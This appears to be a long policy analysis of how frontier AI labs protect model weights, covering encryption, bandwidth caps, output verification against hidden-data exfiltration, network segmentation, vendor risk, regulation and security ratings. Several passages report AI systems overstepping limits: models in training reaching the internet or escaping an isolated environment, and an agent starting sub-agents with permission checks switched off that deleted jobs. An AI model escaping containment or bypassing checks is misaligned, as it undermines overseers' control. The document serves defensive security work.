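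Post-quantum standards use different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI report that their findings don't affect the post-quantum standards published by NIST, the US standards agency. Eight companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, endorsed a faster move to those standards in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

Anthropic had also published research that same week on two of the new standards, ML-KEM for key agreement and ML-DSA for signatures. Otto reports that it found the mathematics behind them somewhat weaker than experts had believed, but not weak enough for a practical attack. Johnson notes that the NSA has announced no plan to abandon ML-KEM. The two pieces of research are unrelated, so a lab shouldn't treat the findings about the new standards as a reason to stay with the older methods.

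A lab can hedge by using hybrid key agreement, which combines an elliptic-curve method with ML-KEM so that an eavesdropper has to break both to recover the shared secret. This adds about two kilobytes to the start of a connection, which is negligible compared with the size of the weights. It can't protect anything the lab sent before adopting it. If a lab has been moving weights between data centres over ordinary encrypted connections, without separately encrypting the weights, it should assume that any recordings of those transfers may eventually become readable.

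### Chrome's certificate deadline

From 15 March 2027, Chrome intends to reject certificate authorities whose keys use ECDSA on P-256, a common elliptic curve, according to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026). A certificate authority signs certificates, which state that a web address belongs to the organisation running it. Visitors to an affected site will get a full-page warning.

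About one in four unexpired web certificates comes from such an authority, according to *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026). Nearly all of these certificates will expire before the deadline anyway, so most website owners need only make sure the replacement comes from an acceptable authority.

Google mentions "increased urgency" and recommends authorities that follow an older NSA list of approved methods, which includes the larger P-384 curve but not P-256. It hasn't said that P-256 is what the AI labs broke, and the deadline would make sense as a precaution even if Google knew of no specific attack on P-256.

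The change does little for model weights. Chrome isn't involved when one server sends a checkpoint to another, and Hurst notes that the rule exempts private certificate authorities, which many companies use for their internal machines. The replacement certificates will use P-384 or RSA, neither of which is post-quantum. Certificates also prove identity at the moment of connection, so even if a lab meets Google's deadline, replacing them doesn't stop someone from recording its weight transfers and decrypting them later.

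### Signatures built into the hardware

Hardware attestation will be among the hardest things to move to new algorithms. To sign reports, a processor relies on keys and algorithms that the maker builds in, and the NSA warns that these may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. Intel's attestation reports use ECDSA on P-256, which Chrome is dropping for certificate authorities. AMD and NVIDIA use P-384.

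Unlike recorded traffic, forged signatures become a danger only once forgery is possible, because a forged report cannot obtain keys retroactively. An ordinary computer could then pass as an approved server and request the weights. The lab would have to stop releasing keys to all machines of the type being impersonated, and its model would go offline wherever those machines served it.

If a lab buys a server in late 2026 and keeps it for five years, the server will still be running in late 2031, well after the federal deadline. The lab should ask the maker how the hardware signs its reports and whether an update can change the signing method. For machines it already has, the lab can require a second proof, such as a connection from a known network that uses post-quantum keys, before the key service releases any keys.

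## Isolated networks and limits on outbound data

Encrypting weights and releasing the keys only to verified hardware protects the copies a lab sends elsewhere. The lab also has readable copies on its training clusters and on the machines that run the model for customers. It can protect these by restricting who and what can reach them, and by limiting how fast data can leave the surrounding network. Anthropic announced a programme of this kind in May 2025, and OpenAI rebuilt its research networks along similar lines in the second half of 2026.

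### Anthropic's ASL-3 measures

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before determining whether the model needed it.

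The security half of Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 standard, set out in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), covers theft by criminals, corporate spies and most employees. It does not cover state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, or employees who can get access to the systems that process weights.

Anthropic uses more than 100 controls to meet the standard. Many were already common at security-conscious organisations, including requiring two people to approve access to weights and allowing only listed programs to run on company devices. The unusual one is a cap on outbound bandwidth from the systems that hold weights. Anthropic called the cap "preliminary" in 2025 and didn't give the rate.

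A lab needs to know what its outbound traffic consists of before it can set a sensible cap. Anthropic found that working on a cap forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems, which also made intrusions easier to detect. A lab can gain this benefit even if its first cap is too loose to stop anyone.

Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. Version 3.0 added a public roadmap with "moonshot R&D" for information security, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026.

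### How size slows a theft

The weights of a one-trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter take up 2 TB, or 16 trillion bits. Copying them over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. At 10 megabits per second, it takes 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days.

| What leaves | 10 gigabits a second | 1 gigabit a second | 100 megabits a second | 10 megabits a second |
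|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 GB | Under 3 minutes | 27 minutes | 4.4 hours | 1.9 days |
| 2 TB | 27 minutes | 4.4 hours | 1.9 days | 18.5 days |
| 12 TB training checkpoint | 2.7 hours | 27 hours | 11 days | 111 days |

A cap on outbound data does little to protect passwords, source code or a vendor's instructions, because few secrets other than model weights are large enough for it to help. The driver records stolen from Uber, at roughly 150 MB, could be sent out in two minutes even at 10 megabits a second.

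The 200 GB row is the safest to plan around because it matches RAND's advice on the useful size of a 2 TB model. For a 200 GB transfer to take 30 days, a lab would have to cap outbound traffic at about 0.6 megabits a second, which is slower than most home connections.

In January 2026, researchers reported that compression weakens any protection that relies only on the size of the weights. They advised labs to make models harder to compress, make weights harder to find and add forensic watermarks, which they considered effective and cheap.

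### The monitoring behind a cap

A cap on the rate of outbound data only gives the lab time to notice a theft and cut it off. The thief can take as much data as the capped rate allows before a person or an automatic system stops the transfer.

| Time until the copying stops | Lost at 10 gigabits a second | Lost at 100 megabits a second | Lost at 10 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4.5 TB | 45 GB | 4.5 GB |
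| 2.5 hours | 11 TB | 113 GB | 11 GB |
| 2 days | 216 TB | 2.2 TB | 216 GB |
| 8 weeks | 6,000 TB | 60 TB | 6 TB |

In August 2026, OpenAI set itself a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying behaviour by a model (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

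日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that on 20 September a model in training reached an outside chatbot because of a mistake in the training environment's network settings. OpenAI's monitoring caught it within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. No weights are known to have left. In two and a half hours, a thief could have made five complete copies of a 2 TB model at 10 gigabits a second, but could have copied only about half of one per cent of it at 10 megabits a second.

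The bottom rows show the effect of slow detection. Uber took two days to learn that an intruder had read its data. With that delay, even a cap of 10 megabits a second lets out 216 GB, more than the 200 GB in RAND's planning assumption. Eight weeks, the length of the gap in the Oracle campaign, would be enough for three full copies. A lab with slow monitoring needs a much tighter cap for the same protection, and at some point the cap interferes with its business.

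The easiest improvement is probably to automate the first response. Anthropic describes security systems that block suspicious traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use. An automatic block will sometimes interrupt a legitimate transfer, but the lab can restart that transfer after a few minutes, whereas it can't undo a theft.

### Checking the traffic that must leave

A server that answers customers has to send data out, which limits how low its cap on outbound data can be. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a service that sends out about 1 TB a day. That averages 93 megabits a second, so a cap of 10 megabits a second would cut off most of its customers.

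Rinberg and colleagues are concerned that an intruder who controls a server running a model could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. If the server sends out 1 TB a day, a 1 TB model could leave in about a day. Simple filters that look for strange text don't reliably catch this, so the researchers check whether the model would have produced each answer.

The check relies on the fact that a model's randomness is repeatable. A language model chooses each token partly at random, but the random numbers all follow from a starting value called a seed. The procedure is:

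1. The serving machine answers a customer, using a seed that the lab has fixed.
2. A separate, isolated machine that the lab trusts receives the prompt, the answer and the seed.
3. The trusted machine runs the same model over the answer and works out which tokens it would have chosen.
4. It scores each difference by how likely an honest server would be to produce it.
5. The lab investigates answers that normal variation can't explain.

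Step 4 is difficult because two uncompromised machines can produce different outputs. Chips round numbers slightly differently, and when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen. But the trusted machine can process a finished answer in parallel, typically three to ten times faster than a server can generate one.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. On a 30-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen, it cut the share of traffic that could carry hidden data to below 0.5 per cent. At that rate, stealing the 1 TB model would take over 200 days instead of one. The false alarm rate is less certain, because it is given as under 1 per cent in the paper's abstract and 0.01 per cent in the main text. For a service with a million answers a day, that difference could determine whether the method is usable.

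A follow-up suggests that false alarms were a serious problem. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) found that between 41 and 87 per cent of complete answers from honest servers contained at least one mismatch, depending on the model. When they set the earlier method to raise an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous, it raised one in nearly every harmless series of 250 answers. This is a harsh test, since Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine results over time.

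Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' detection method adds up weak evidence across many answers and limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1 per cent. Against the less informed of two simulated intruders, it caught every leak after a median of 6 to 14 answers. A better-informed intruder who leaked more slowly sometimes went undetected for all 250 answers. On one model, the method missed a leak of about 0.03 bits per token. Leaking a 2 TB model at that rate would take more than 500 trillion tokens, but leaking a password would take far fewer. They conclude that checking answers can limit leaks by this route but can't stop them entirely.

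The 1 per cent limit holds only while the model, the serving software and the mix of customer questions stay as they were during calibration, and all three change often at a frontier lab. The trusted machine also needs its own copy of the weights, which the lab must protect too.

### Two-person approval

At Anthropic, an employee who needs access to weights logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason and gets approval from a second person at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers approval by several people for sensitive actions, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

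Requiring a second person to approve each request mainly protects against stolen accounts. Suppose an intruder has a 5 per cent chance of taking over any given employee's account. If the chances are independent, the intruder has only a 0.25 per cent chance of taking over both the requester's and the approver's accounts. They often aren't independent, as in LiteLLM's October compromise, where one stolen token led to both approvals. A physical key makes this harder because someone has to press a button on the device, which an intruder can't do with a copied token.

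Two-person approval offers less protection when the two people conspire or the approver agrees to everything. An engineer who gets 40 requests a day is likely to soon stop reading the reasons. Labs can reduce the number of requests by letting researchers run approved experiments on a model without opening its files. Requests for the files then become rare enough for the approver to discuss each one.

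Approval also applies only to people. A serving machine loads weights automatically whenever it starts, so an intruder who takes it over doesn't need approval to access them. The cap on outbound data and the checks on the model's answers have to protect the weights in that case.

### Control over software

Anthropic also restricts which programs its devices will run, a practice called binary allowlisting. Before a program starts, the device checks it against an approved list and blocks it if it isn't there. Ordinary antivirus software lets everything run except what it identifies as harmful, so it can miss new malware.

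Anthropic claims only that allowlisting blocks "less sophisticated malware", which is reasonable. The poisoned LiteLLM packages ran inside Python, and a lab that builds AI models can hardly leave Python off its list. Waiting periods and pinned versions work better against malicious packages. Allowlisting is also easier to enforce on office laptops than on research clusters, where people write and run new code all day.

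For its own software, Anthropic requires extra reviews of some changes, a cryptographic signature on every change and named owners for the most important code. These rules apply to repositories that contain weights or security systems, presumably including the code that enforces the cap on outbound data. Without them, an attacker who stole one engineer's account might be able to raise the cap.

### Segmentation at the scale of a lab

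A cap on outbound data works best around a small part of the network. If weights are on research clusters, laptops, test machines and three cloud accounts, the lab has to watch every connection out of all of them. To segment its network, the lab first lists every copy of the weights, then decides on the few places where copies may exist. Anthropic restricts storage locations this way, and under its lower security standard, ASL-2, it had already limited weights to approved systems.

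The lab then blocks all connections between areas and allows only the ones it needs. One possible layout is:

| Area | May it hold weights? | Connections to weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Yes | Saves checkpoints to approved storage |
| Checkpoint storage | Yes | Accepts only the training and serving clusters |
| Serving cluster | Only models in use | Loads approved files; answers leave through a capped gateway |
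| Offices and laptops | No | None; staff submit jobs and see results |
| Build systems | No | None; finished software travels one way, after checks |
| Vendor environments | Only where the vendor's work requires it | None to the lab's storage or to other vendors |

With this layout, the infected laptops at OpenAI and the machines running the altered scanner at LiteLLM would have had no route to model weights. An intruder would need to break into a second area to reach them, which would take time and give the lab another chance to notice.

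Each area also needs its own administrator accounts, and each vendor needs its own environment. Otherwise one stolen login could give access to several areas, as Fireworks' internal credentials gave access to its customers' accounts.

When labs isolate a network, they are most likely to overlook shared services. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of an isolated test environment through an internal service that supplied software packages, 日本時事新聞 reports. The isolated machines could reach this service, which could reach the internet. OpenAI has since reconfigured its research environment to remove shared services that might be vulnerable. An internal copy of public packages is a good defence against poisoned software, but the copy inside the isolated area should have no internet connection. A separate machine outside can download each package and check it before passing it in.

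### Training without the internet

*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, reports that the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, a stricter measure than a cap on outbound data. Models that need to practise searching use a stored copy of the web, according to Kitson's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (2026).

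OpenAI did this mainly to contain its own models after the July break-in at Hugging Face, but a thief inside the training cluster faces the same barriers. 日本時事新聞 describes three layers:

- A sandbox restricts what the model can do.
- A virtual machine separates the work from the computer underneath.
- Network and cloud barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet.

OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continually try to break through, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can use a central control system to halt a model's output within 35 seconds, whereas stopping the job in September took hours. The lab also needs an equally fast way to cut the network connection, because a human thief can copy files even when the model isn't running.

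The September incident is also a reason not to rely on a design alone. On 18 August, OpenAI had said that a single compromise should not be enough to give access to the internet. Just over a month later, one faulty setting allowed limited access. OpenAI responded by adding blocks at two independent layers. The constant testing may be the most valuable part of the new arrangement, because a barrier can fail without anyone deliberately changing it.

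The isolation ends when employees start using a model for real work. The model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on monitoring at this stage. The serving machines still hold the weights, but a lab can keep some of the protection by running the model's tools on separate machines from the model, so that a tool with internet access has no path to the weight files.

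Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it might eventually have to keep weights on airgapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. It described its bandwidth caps as a step in that direction. Airgapping could work for stored checkpoints and unreleased models, but not for a model with paying customers, because its answers have to be sent outside the network.

### What the restrictions cost

OpenAI said its new security requirements brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in August many jobs were still waiting to move to the new environment. The company estimated that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the work it monitors. After the September incident, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days, until 1 October.

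Legitimate copies of model weights are the hardest traffic to fit under a cap. The *K2-Horizon* team's schedule would produce about 90 long-term checkpoints of 4.5 TB each, or 405 TB in total. Moving them to another data centre at 10 megabits a second would take about ten years. Any lab that trains a model in one place and serves it from another therefore needs a fast route exempt from the ordinary cap.

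The lab can also restrict that route by connecting only two named storage systems, requiring two people to approve any new destination, and encrypting the weights before they leave. Because the lab knows in advance how much data should move, it should investigate if the schedule calls for one 4.5 TB checkpoint and 9 TB crosses the link. Both data centres need the same protection, because a thief will prefer the weaker one.

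Exceptions to limits on outbound data tend to accumulate. A researcher with a deadline may get a temporary route out of the network that is still open a year later. In 2025, Anthropic listed "exceptions and bypasses" among the things it still had to reduce, and every lab with controls this strict probably needs to do the same. Exceptions that expire by default, as Anthropic's permissions for access to weights do, are less likely to remain after they are no longer needed.

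### Copies held by vendors

Isolating the lab's network and capping its outbound data do not protect a copy that the lab has given to an outside inference host. A thief who breaks into the host takes the weights over the host's network, so the theft doesn't count toward the lab's cap or trigger its alarms. If the lab limited its own outbound traffic to 10 megabits per second, stealing a 2 TB model over its network would take 18.5 days. Stealing the same model from a host with an uncapped 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take 27 minutes.

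A lab's two-person approval rules and network segmentation don't extend to a company that hosts its model weights. The lab's employees may need a colleague's permission to open the files, but the host's administrators follow the host's rules.

Anthropic requires partners that run its models to have equivalent controls, and it names multi-factor authentication, code review by several people, logical separation, protection against insiders, audit logs, penetration tests and access approval. Outbound limits are not on that list, although "equivalent" could include them. The contract should explicitly set an outbound rate limit and a deadline for responding to alerts, and give the lab the right to test both.

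A host that serves many companies' models sends out far more data than any one model requires, so a single cap on outbound data for its whole network would be too loose to protect any of them. The lab's model needs its own network segment, with a cap based only on that model's traffic.

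## Published security standards and where the labs stand

A lab that requires its inference host to have "equivalent" controls needs a standard to compare them with. The most demanding published standards are voluntary, and the laws leave each lab considerable freedom to choose which attackers to defend against.

### RAND's supply chain rules and the drafts for SL5

From SL3 upwards, RAND expects suppliers that could reach sensitive material to match the lab's own security, so a lab that moves from SL3 to SL4 must bring its suppliers up with it or replace them. A data vendor with one office could probably manage this, but a cloud provider with many other customers may see no reason to rebuild its data centres for one lab. SL5 requires labs to make what they need themselves or get it from "extremely reliable" sources. Few labs could make their own chips, so meeting SL5 depends heavily on what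 "extremely reliable" means.

RAND wanted the levels to give labs and governments a common way to discuss security, partly because one security team's unusual view could have consequences far beyond its company. But the scale is voluntary and has no official auditor. If a lab claims to be at SL3 and an outsider disagrees, they have no agreed way to settle the matter.

RAND described SL5 only as a benchmark, and a group of security specialists called the SL5 Task Force has been drafting more detailed requirements so that labs can start on the slow parts, such as data centre design, before they know whether they will need SL5. The drafts are voluntary, and they may change after a lab has started building to them.

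### European and American law

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, but it doesn't define "adequate". The Act's timetable gave the European Commission the power to enforce this requirement with fines from August 2026.

The EU's code of practice fills in much of the detail of the AI Act. Signing it is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. A developer that doesn't sign has to show another way that it complies with the Act.

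Under the code's security commitment, each developer must say which attackers its security is meant to stop, including outsiders without state backing, insiders and any other attackers it expects. A lab that publicly warns about Chinese espionage would therefore struggle to justify leaving state-backed attackers off its list. However, the code doesn't specify a RAND level that developers have to reach.

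The code's measures include a register of every device and location where the weights are stored. On a plain reading, this includes an inference host's machines, but the duty falls on the developer, and the host makes no commitment under the code. The developer sends its safety framework and its reports on individual models to the Commission's AI Office. The code exempts models less capable than one that anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing them.

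California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer protects unreleased weights from being changed or transferred without permission by insiders or outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of protection, so a lab could write that it doesn't defend against foreign intelligence services and still comply.

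SB 53 prohibits a developer from making materially false statements about whether it follows its published framework. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a frontier lab, so embarrassment may be the greater deterrent. The law doesn't specifically regulate the companies that host a developer's weights.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach and is due to take effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases under California's law.

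Under the EU code, a developer should report the theft of a frontier model from an inference host within five days of learning about it, even if nobody is hurt. SB 53 may not require a report at all in that case, because it counts stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury. By the time someone is hurt, a state agency could do very little about the stolen copy.

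| Document | Binding? | Copies held by vendors | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's SL3 to SL5 | No | Bars outside services from the weights; suppliers must match the lab | Nobody officially |
| SL5 drafts | No | Intended to build on RAND's SL5 | Nobody yet |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Covers the model and its physical infrastructure, without naming vendors | The European Commission |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary to sign | The register of locations should include them | The Commission's AI Office |
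| California's SB 53 | Yes, for large developers | Only as far as the lab's own framework covers them | The attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | No separate standard for hosts | A state office |

None of the documents in the table gives a lab a ready-made clause for a hosting contract. The lab would do better to write out the controls it wants, with numbers where possible, than to require compliance with one of them.

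### Protecting know-how in shared tools

A state might want to steal algorithmic insights as well as weights. These insights are the methods and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper to train, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's framework to cover them. Between 2012 and 2023, improvements in these methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. Two years of progress at that rate cuts the requirement to an eighth, so a rival who stole two years' worth of methods could save a great deal of money.

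The study lists 44 ways of acquiring insights and sets out five security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the same five classes of attacker as the levels for weights. It describes what each level would take but doesn't recommend one. The levels supplement weight security, partly because stolen weights can reveal how a lab built the model. A lab may still aim higher for one asset than the other, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

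Few employees need to open a weight file, but a useful method may be described in a chat thread or planning document that many colleagues can read. A cap on outbound data doesn't protect the method either, because a 100 KB document can be sent in less than a tenth of a second at 10 megabits a second.

This makes shared tools an obvious target. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, by attacksurfaceai, recounts that in 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. This did not require access to a training cluster. The data stolen from Mercor included references to Meta's training methods, so a lab's know-how can also leak through a vendor that never receives a model.

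Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalisation their central principle. A lab divides its information, people and systems so that fewer people know a valuable method in full and fewer machines hold all of it. A chat service that the whole company can search works against this.

The panel rated human spying, weak procedures and careless staff as highly feasible routes for all five classes of attacker. For example, an employee might reveal a method in a conference talk without realising it. The controls at ISL1 and ISL2 are mostly ordinary good practice. ISL3 adds formal data classification, an insider threat programme, network segmentation and checks on suppliers.

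ISL4 and ISL5 would change how a lab works and may involve isolated rooms shielded against electronic eavesdropping, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these levels to conflict with productivity more than protecting weights does. That seems right, since a researcher can run experiments on a model without seeing its weights but can't improve a method without knowing what it is.

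### The December 2026 ratings

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below SL3 for model weights (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). A lab at SL3 can keep out criminal groups but can't reliably stop skilled hackers who work for a government.

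Accounts of the report differ slightly. Mehta, in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts the labs at or below level 3, which is a wide range. Faisal and ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) put them at level 3 or slightly below it. The published accounts don't list which level 3 measures the labs fail. One may be the ban on outside services having access to weights, which is hard to reconcile with serving a model from a commercial cloud.

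Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has examined how both labs protect themselves, told the newspaper that the companies were "not even fully" at SL3. She said this was well below what they needed against a country as capable as China, and that she and others had been warning about it for years. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the labs' spending on security didn't match what they say about the risks.

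Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This is a fair objection to a precise rating, because an outsider can't see whether a company has applied a control to every machine or only announced it, and may not know about controls the company keeps secret. But an outsider's rating could be too high as well as too low. In September 2026, LiteLLM looked well defended from outside, but a master key it had marked for revocation four months earlier still worked.

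The objection also doesn't affect the main finding. Anthropic says its safeguards are not designed to stop the most capable state attackers, so the disagreement is about whether it has fully reached SL3, and nobody involved claims it has reached SL4.

Other evidence fits a rating around SL3. The essay by attacksurfaceai also puts frontier companies at roughly that level. In September, researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI with help from Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. That doesn't show they could have taken any weights, but a small team with an AI model got further than its size would suggest. That matters for RAND's categories, which depend on how many skilled people an attacker can afford.

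The labs are responding partly by recruiting from American intelligence agencies, and OpenAI's recruits reportedly include people from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Former intelligence officers should be particularly useful against human spying, which technical controls handle badly, but they can't quickly change who runs the data centres.

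### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic published its second risk report, covering February to July, on 14 August 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the security appendix puts both sophisticated insiders and state attackers who use new chains of zero-day flaws "out of scope" for the ASL-3 protections. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop such attackers, and Faisal notes that the company says it is investing heavily to be able to do so.

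That scope has hardly changed since Anthropic introduced the measures in May 2025, although the models have become much more capable. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff heavily use an unreleased model, called Model 2, for coding and other work. It is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, so a state might well prefer to steal it over any model Anthropic sells.

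The appendix gives three reasons to expect the problem to get harder:

- **More places to attack.** Anthropic keeps adding computing power from different providers, and their security isn't equally mature.
- **Faster attackers.** AI models are improving more quickly than defences.
- **A stronger motive.** As Anthropic makes it harder to misuse a model or train an imitation from its answers, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

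The first reason matters most for copies held by third parties. A lab that keeps improving its own network could still make its weights easier to steal by renting machines from a provider with weaker security.

The appendix lists ten controls. They include familiar ones, such as bandwidth limits and two-party approval, as well as hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts and rules that reject sensitive operations from unapproved network locations. The last two would make a stolen cloud credential considerably less useful. In the public version, Anthropic has redacted caveats about six of the ten controls and doesn't say which six. Redaction is reasonable because the caveats could help an attacker, but it means outsiders can't tell how complete any control is.

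Outsiders have checked some of Anthropic's claims. Early in 2026, a member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat the company's system for monitoring its models' behaviour. The tester found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. The exercise did not cover the protection of weights, but it shows that a lab can give a critic enough access for a useful test. Anthropic could answer its objection to RAND's ratings by arranging a similar test of its weight security.

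Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, can request an outside review of the whole risk report. Thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested one for this report, and argues that it should next time.

### Vendor and insider incidents in the report

The report also describes how contractors at data-labelling vendors used a flaw in a data collection platform in April to obtain an API key, which gave them access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. This is probably the same episode as the Discord group's use of Mythos, although the press account focused on a contractor's existing access and a guessed address. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that nobody took weights or customer data.

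Anthropic contained the problem quickly, within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip. But Mythos had already been exposed for roughly 336 hours, so earlier detection could have prevented nearly all of the exposure, while faster containment could have shortened it by less than half a per cent.

A second incident involved the same vendors' platforms. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting stopped Anthropic's biological weapons filters from blocking any traffic from companies that supply human feedback. The same setting turned off the log of what the filters would have caught. About 50,000 people, vetted only by those vendors, had roughly 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's models during that period. A later search of stored transcripts found no worrying misuse.

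Neither incident exposed weights, but in both cases a vendor's environment had weaker controls than the lab's ordinary service. A lab that adds a control needs to check that it also covers vendor traffic. Sending a harmless message through each vendor's connection every day, to test whether it triggered the filter, would have revealed the second fault within a day instead of after eleven months.

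The risk from insiders now includes software that acts on their behalf. In one case, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, one of which deleted a large number of jobs. Nobody was monitoring the agents, so staff found out only because the jobs were missing. An agent that copied files would have left no such sign. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents from skipping the checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all use of sensitive clusters.

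### Whether a lab can be safer than its cloud provider

The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a lab's weights can be no safer than the companies that host them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) promised protection against corporate espionage teams, but Anthropic's weights are on other companies' machines. The essay concludes that Anthropic is probably breaking this commitment because it probably could not stop an espionage team at one of those companies.

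Whether Anthropic is keeping its promise depends partly on the policy's wording. The policy excluded about ten non-state groups with state-level resources from the attackers it covered, and Amazon or Google might be among them. It did cover insiders, but counting every employee of a cloud provider as an Anthropic insider is a stretch. On a narrow reading, Anthropic could be keeping its promise while its weights remain exposed to the cloud provider that hosts them.

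The essay's practical point still holds, despite that defence, for any host that can read the weights. Confidential computing weakens the point, but physical attacks can still defeat the hardware, so the point still applies.

For a lab that stores its weights with several providers, the weakest one matters most. Suppose each of three providers has a 2 per cent chance of losing the weights in a given year, and the risks are independent. The lab's total risk is about 6 per cent. Adding a fourth provider with a 10 per cent risk raises the total to about 15 per cent, and no improvement at the first three could bring it below 10 per cent.

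### Should governments require more?

Neuberger said the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". The case for a requirement is that a lab would lose revenue and some of its lead if its model were stolen, but the public would face the cyberattacks or weapons that the model might make easier. A lab that weighs only its own losses will therefore spend too little on preventing theft.

According to Rosen, stronger security would involve cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and letting fewer employees see sensitive information. Mehta reports that these measures could slow the development of new models. If only one lab adopted them, it would fall behind its competitors, so each lab has a reason to wait.

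As a rough calculation, suppose a lab is six months ahead of a foreign rival, stronger security would delay it by one month, and a theft would wipe out its lead. If the measures made theft practically impossible, the delay would be worthwhile whenever the chance of theft without them was above one in six. If they only halved the chance of theft, the chance without them would have to be above about 29 per cent. These thresholds are based only on the lead, and would be lower if the stolen model would also be dangerous in other hands.

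They also leave out domestic competitors. If the law required every American lab to secure its weights, none would fall behind the others by doing so, which is the best argument for legislation over voluntary promises. Such a law would not slow Chinese developers, but a lab that moves more slowly and keeps its weights may stay further ahead of them than a faster lab that has a model stolen every year.

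A law requiring SL4 by a deadline several years away would be more sensible than one requiring SL3 or requiring SL5 next year. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 unachievable, so companies told to reach it next year would either stop work or redefine the term. Requiring SL3 would add little, because the labs have nearly met it already. For an SL4 law to work, inspectors would need to see the systems of both the lab and its hosts. Ratings made without that access would lead to the same argument as in December, but as a legal dispute.

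Rosen wants the US government to give labs classified threat assessments and specialist help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that some measures at the top two levels may be impossible without government involvement. They advise any lab that might need those levels to plan its buildings, vetting and supplier checks now. Government vetting would create a problem of its own, because frontier labs employ many foreign researchers who might not pass it.

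In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI also opposes limiting advanced cyber abilities to a few chosen organisations. It wants defenders, including government agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and software companies, to have broad access under clear rules and strong safety practices. A lab can provide broad access through its own servers without creating new copies of the weights. But if it needs more outside hosts to meet demand, each one becomes another place from which a thief could take the model.

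A lab can reduce the conflict by protecting different models at different levels. A model for internal use only, such as Model 2, doesn't need to be on every provider's machines or serve millions of customers. The lab could keep it in one or two data centres with far stricter controls, and accept that the few hundred people who need it most would work more slowly. That would protect the most capable weights first and let the lab learn how much of a burden SL4 is before applying it to its products.
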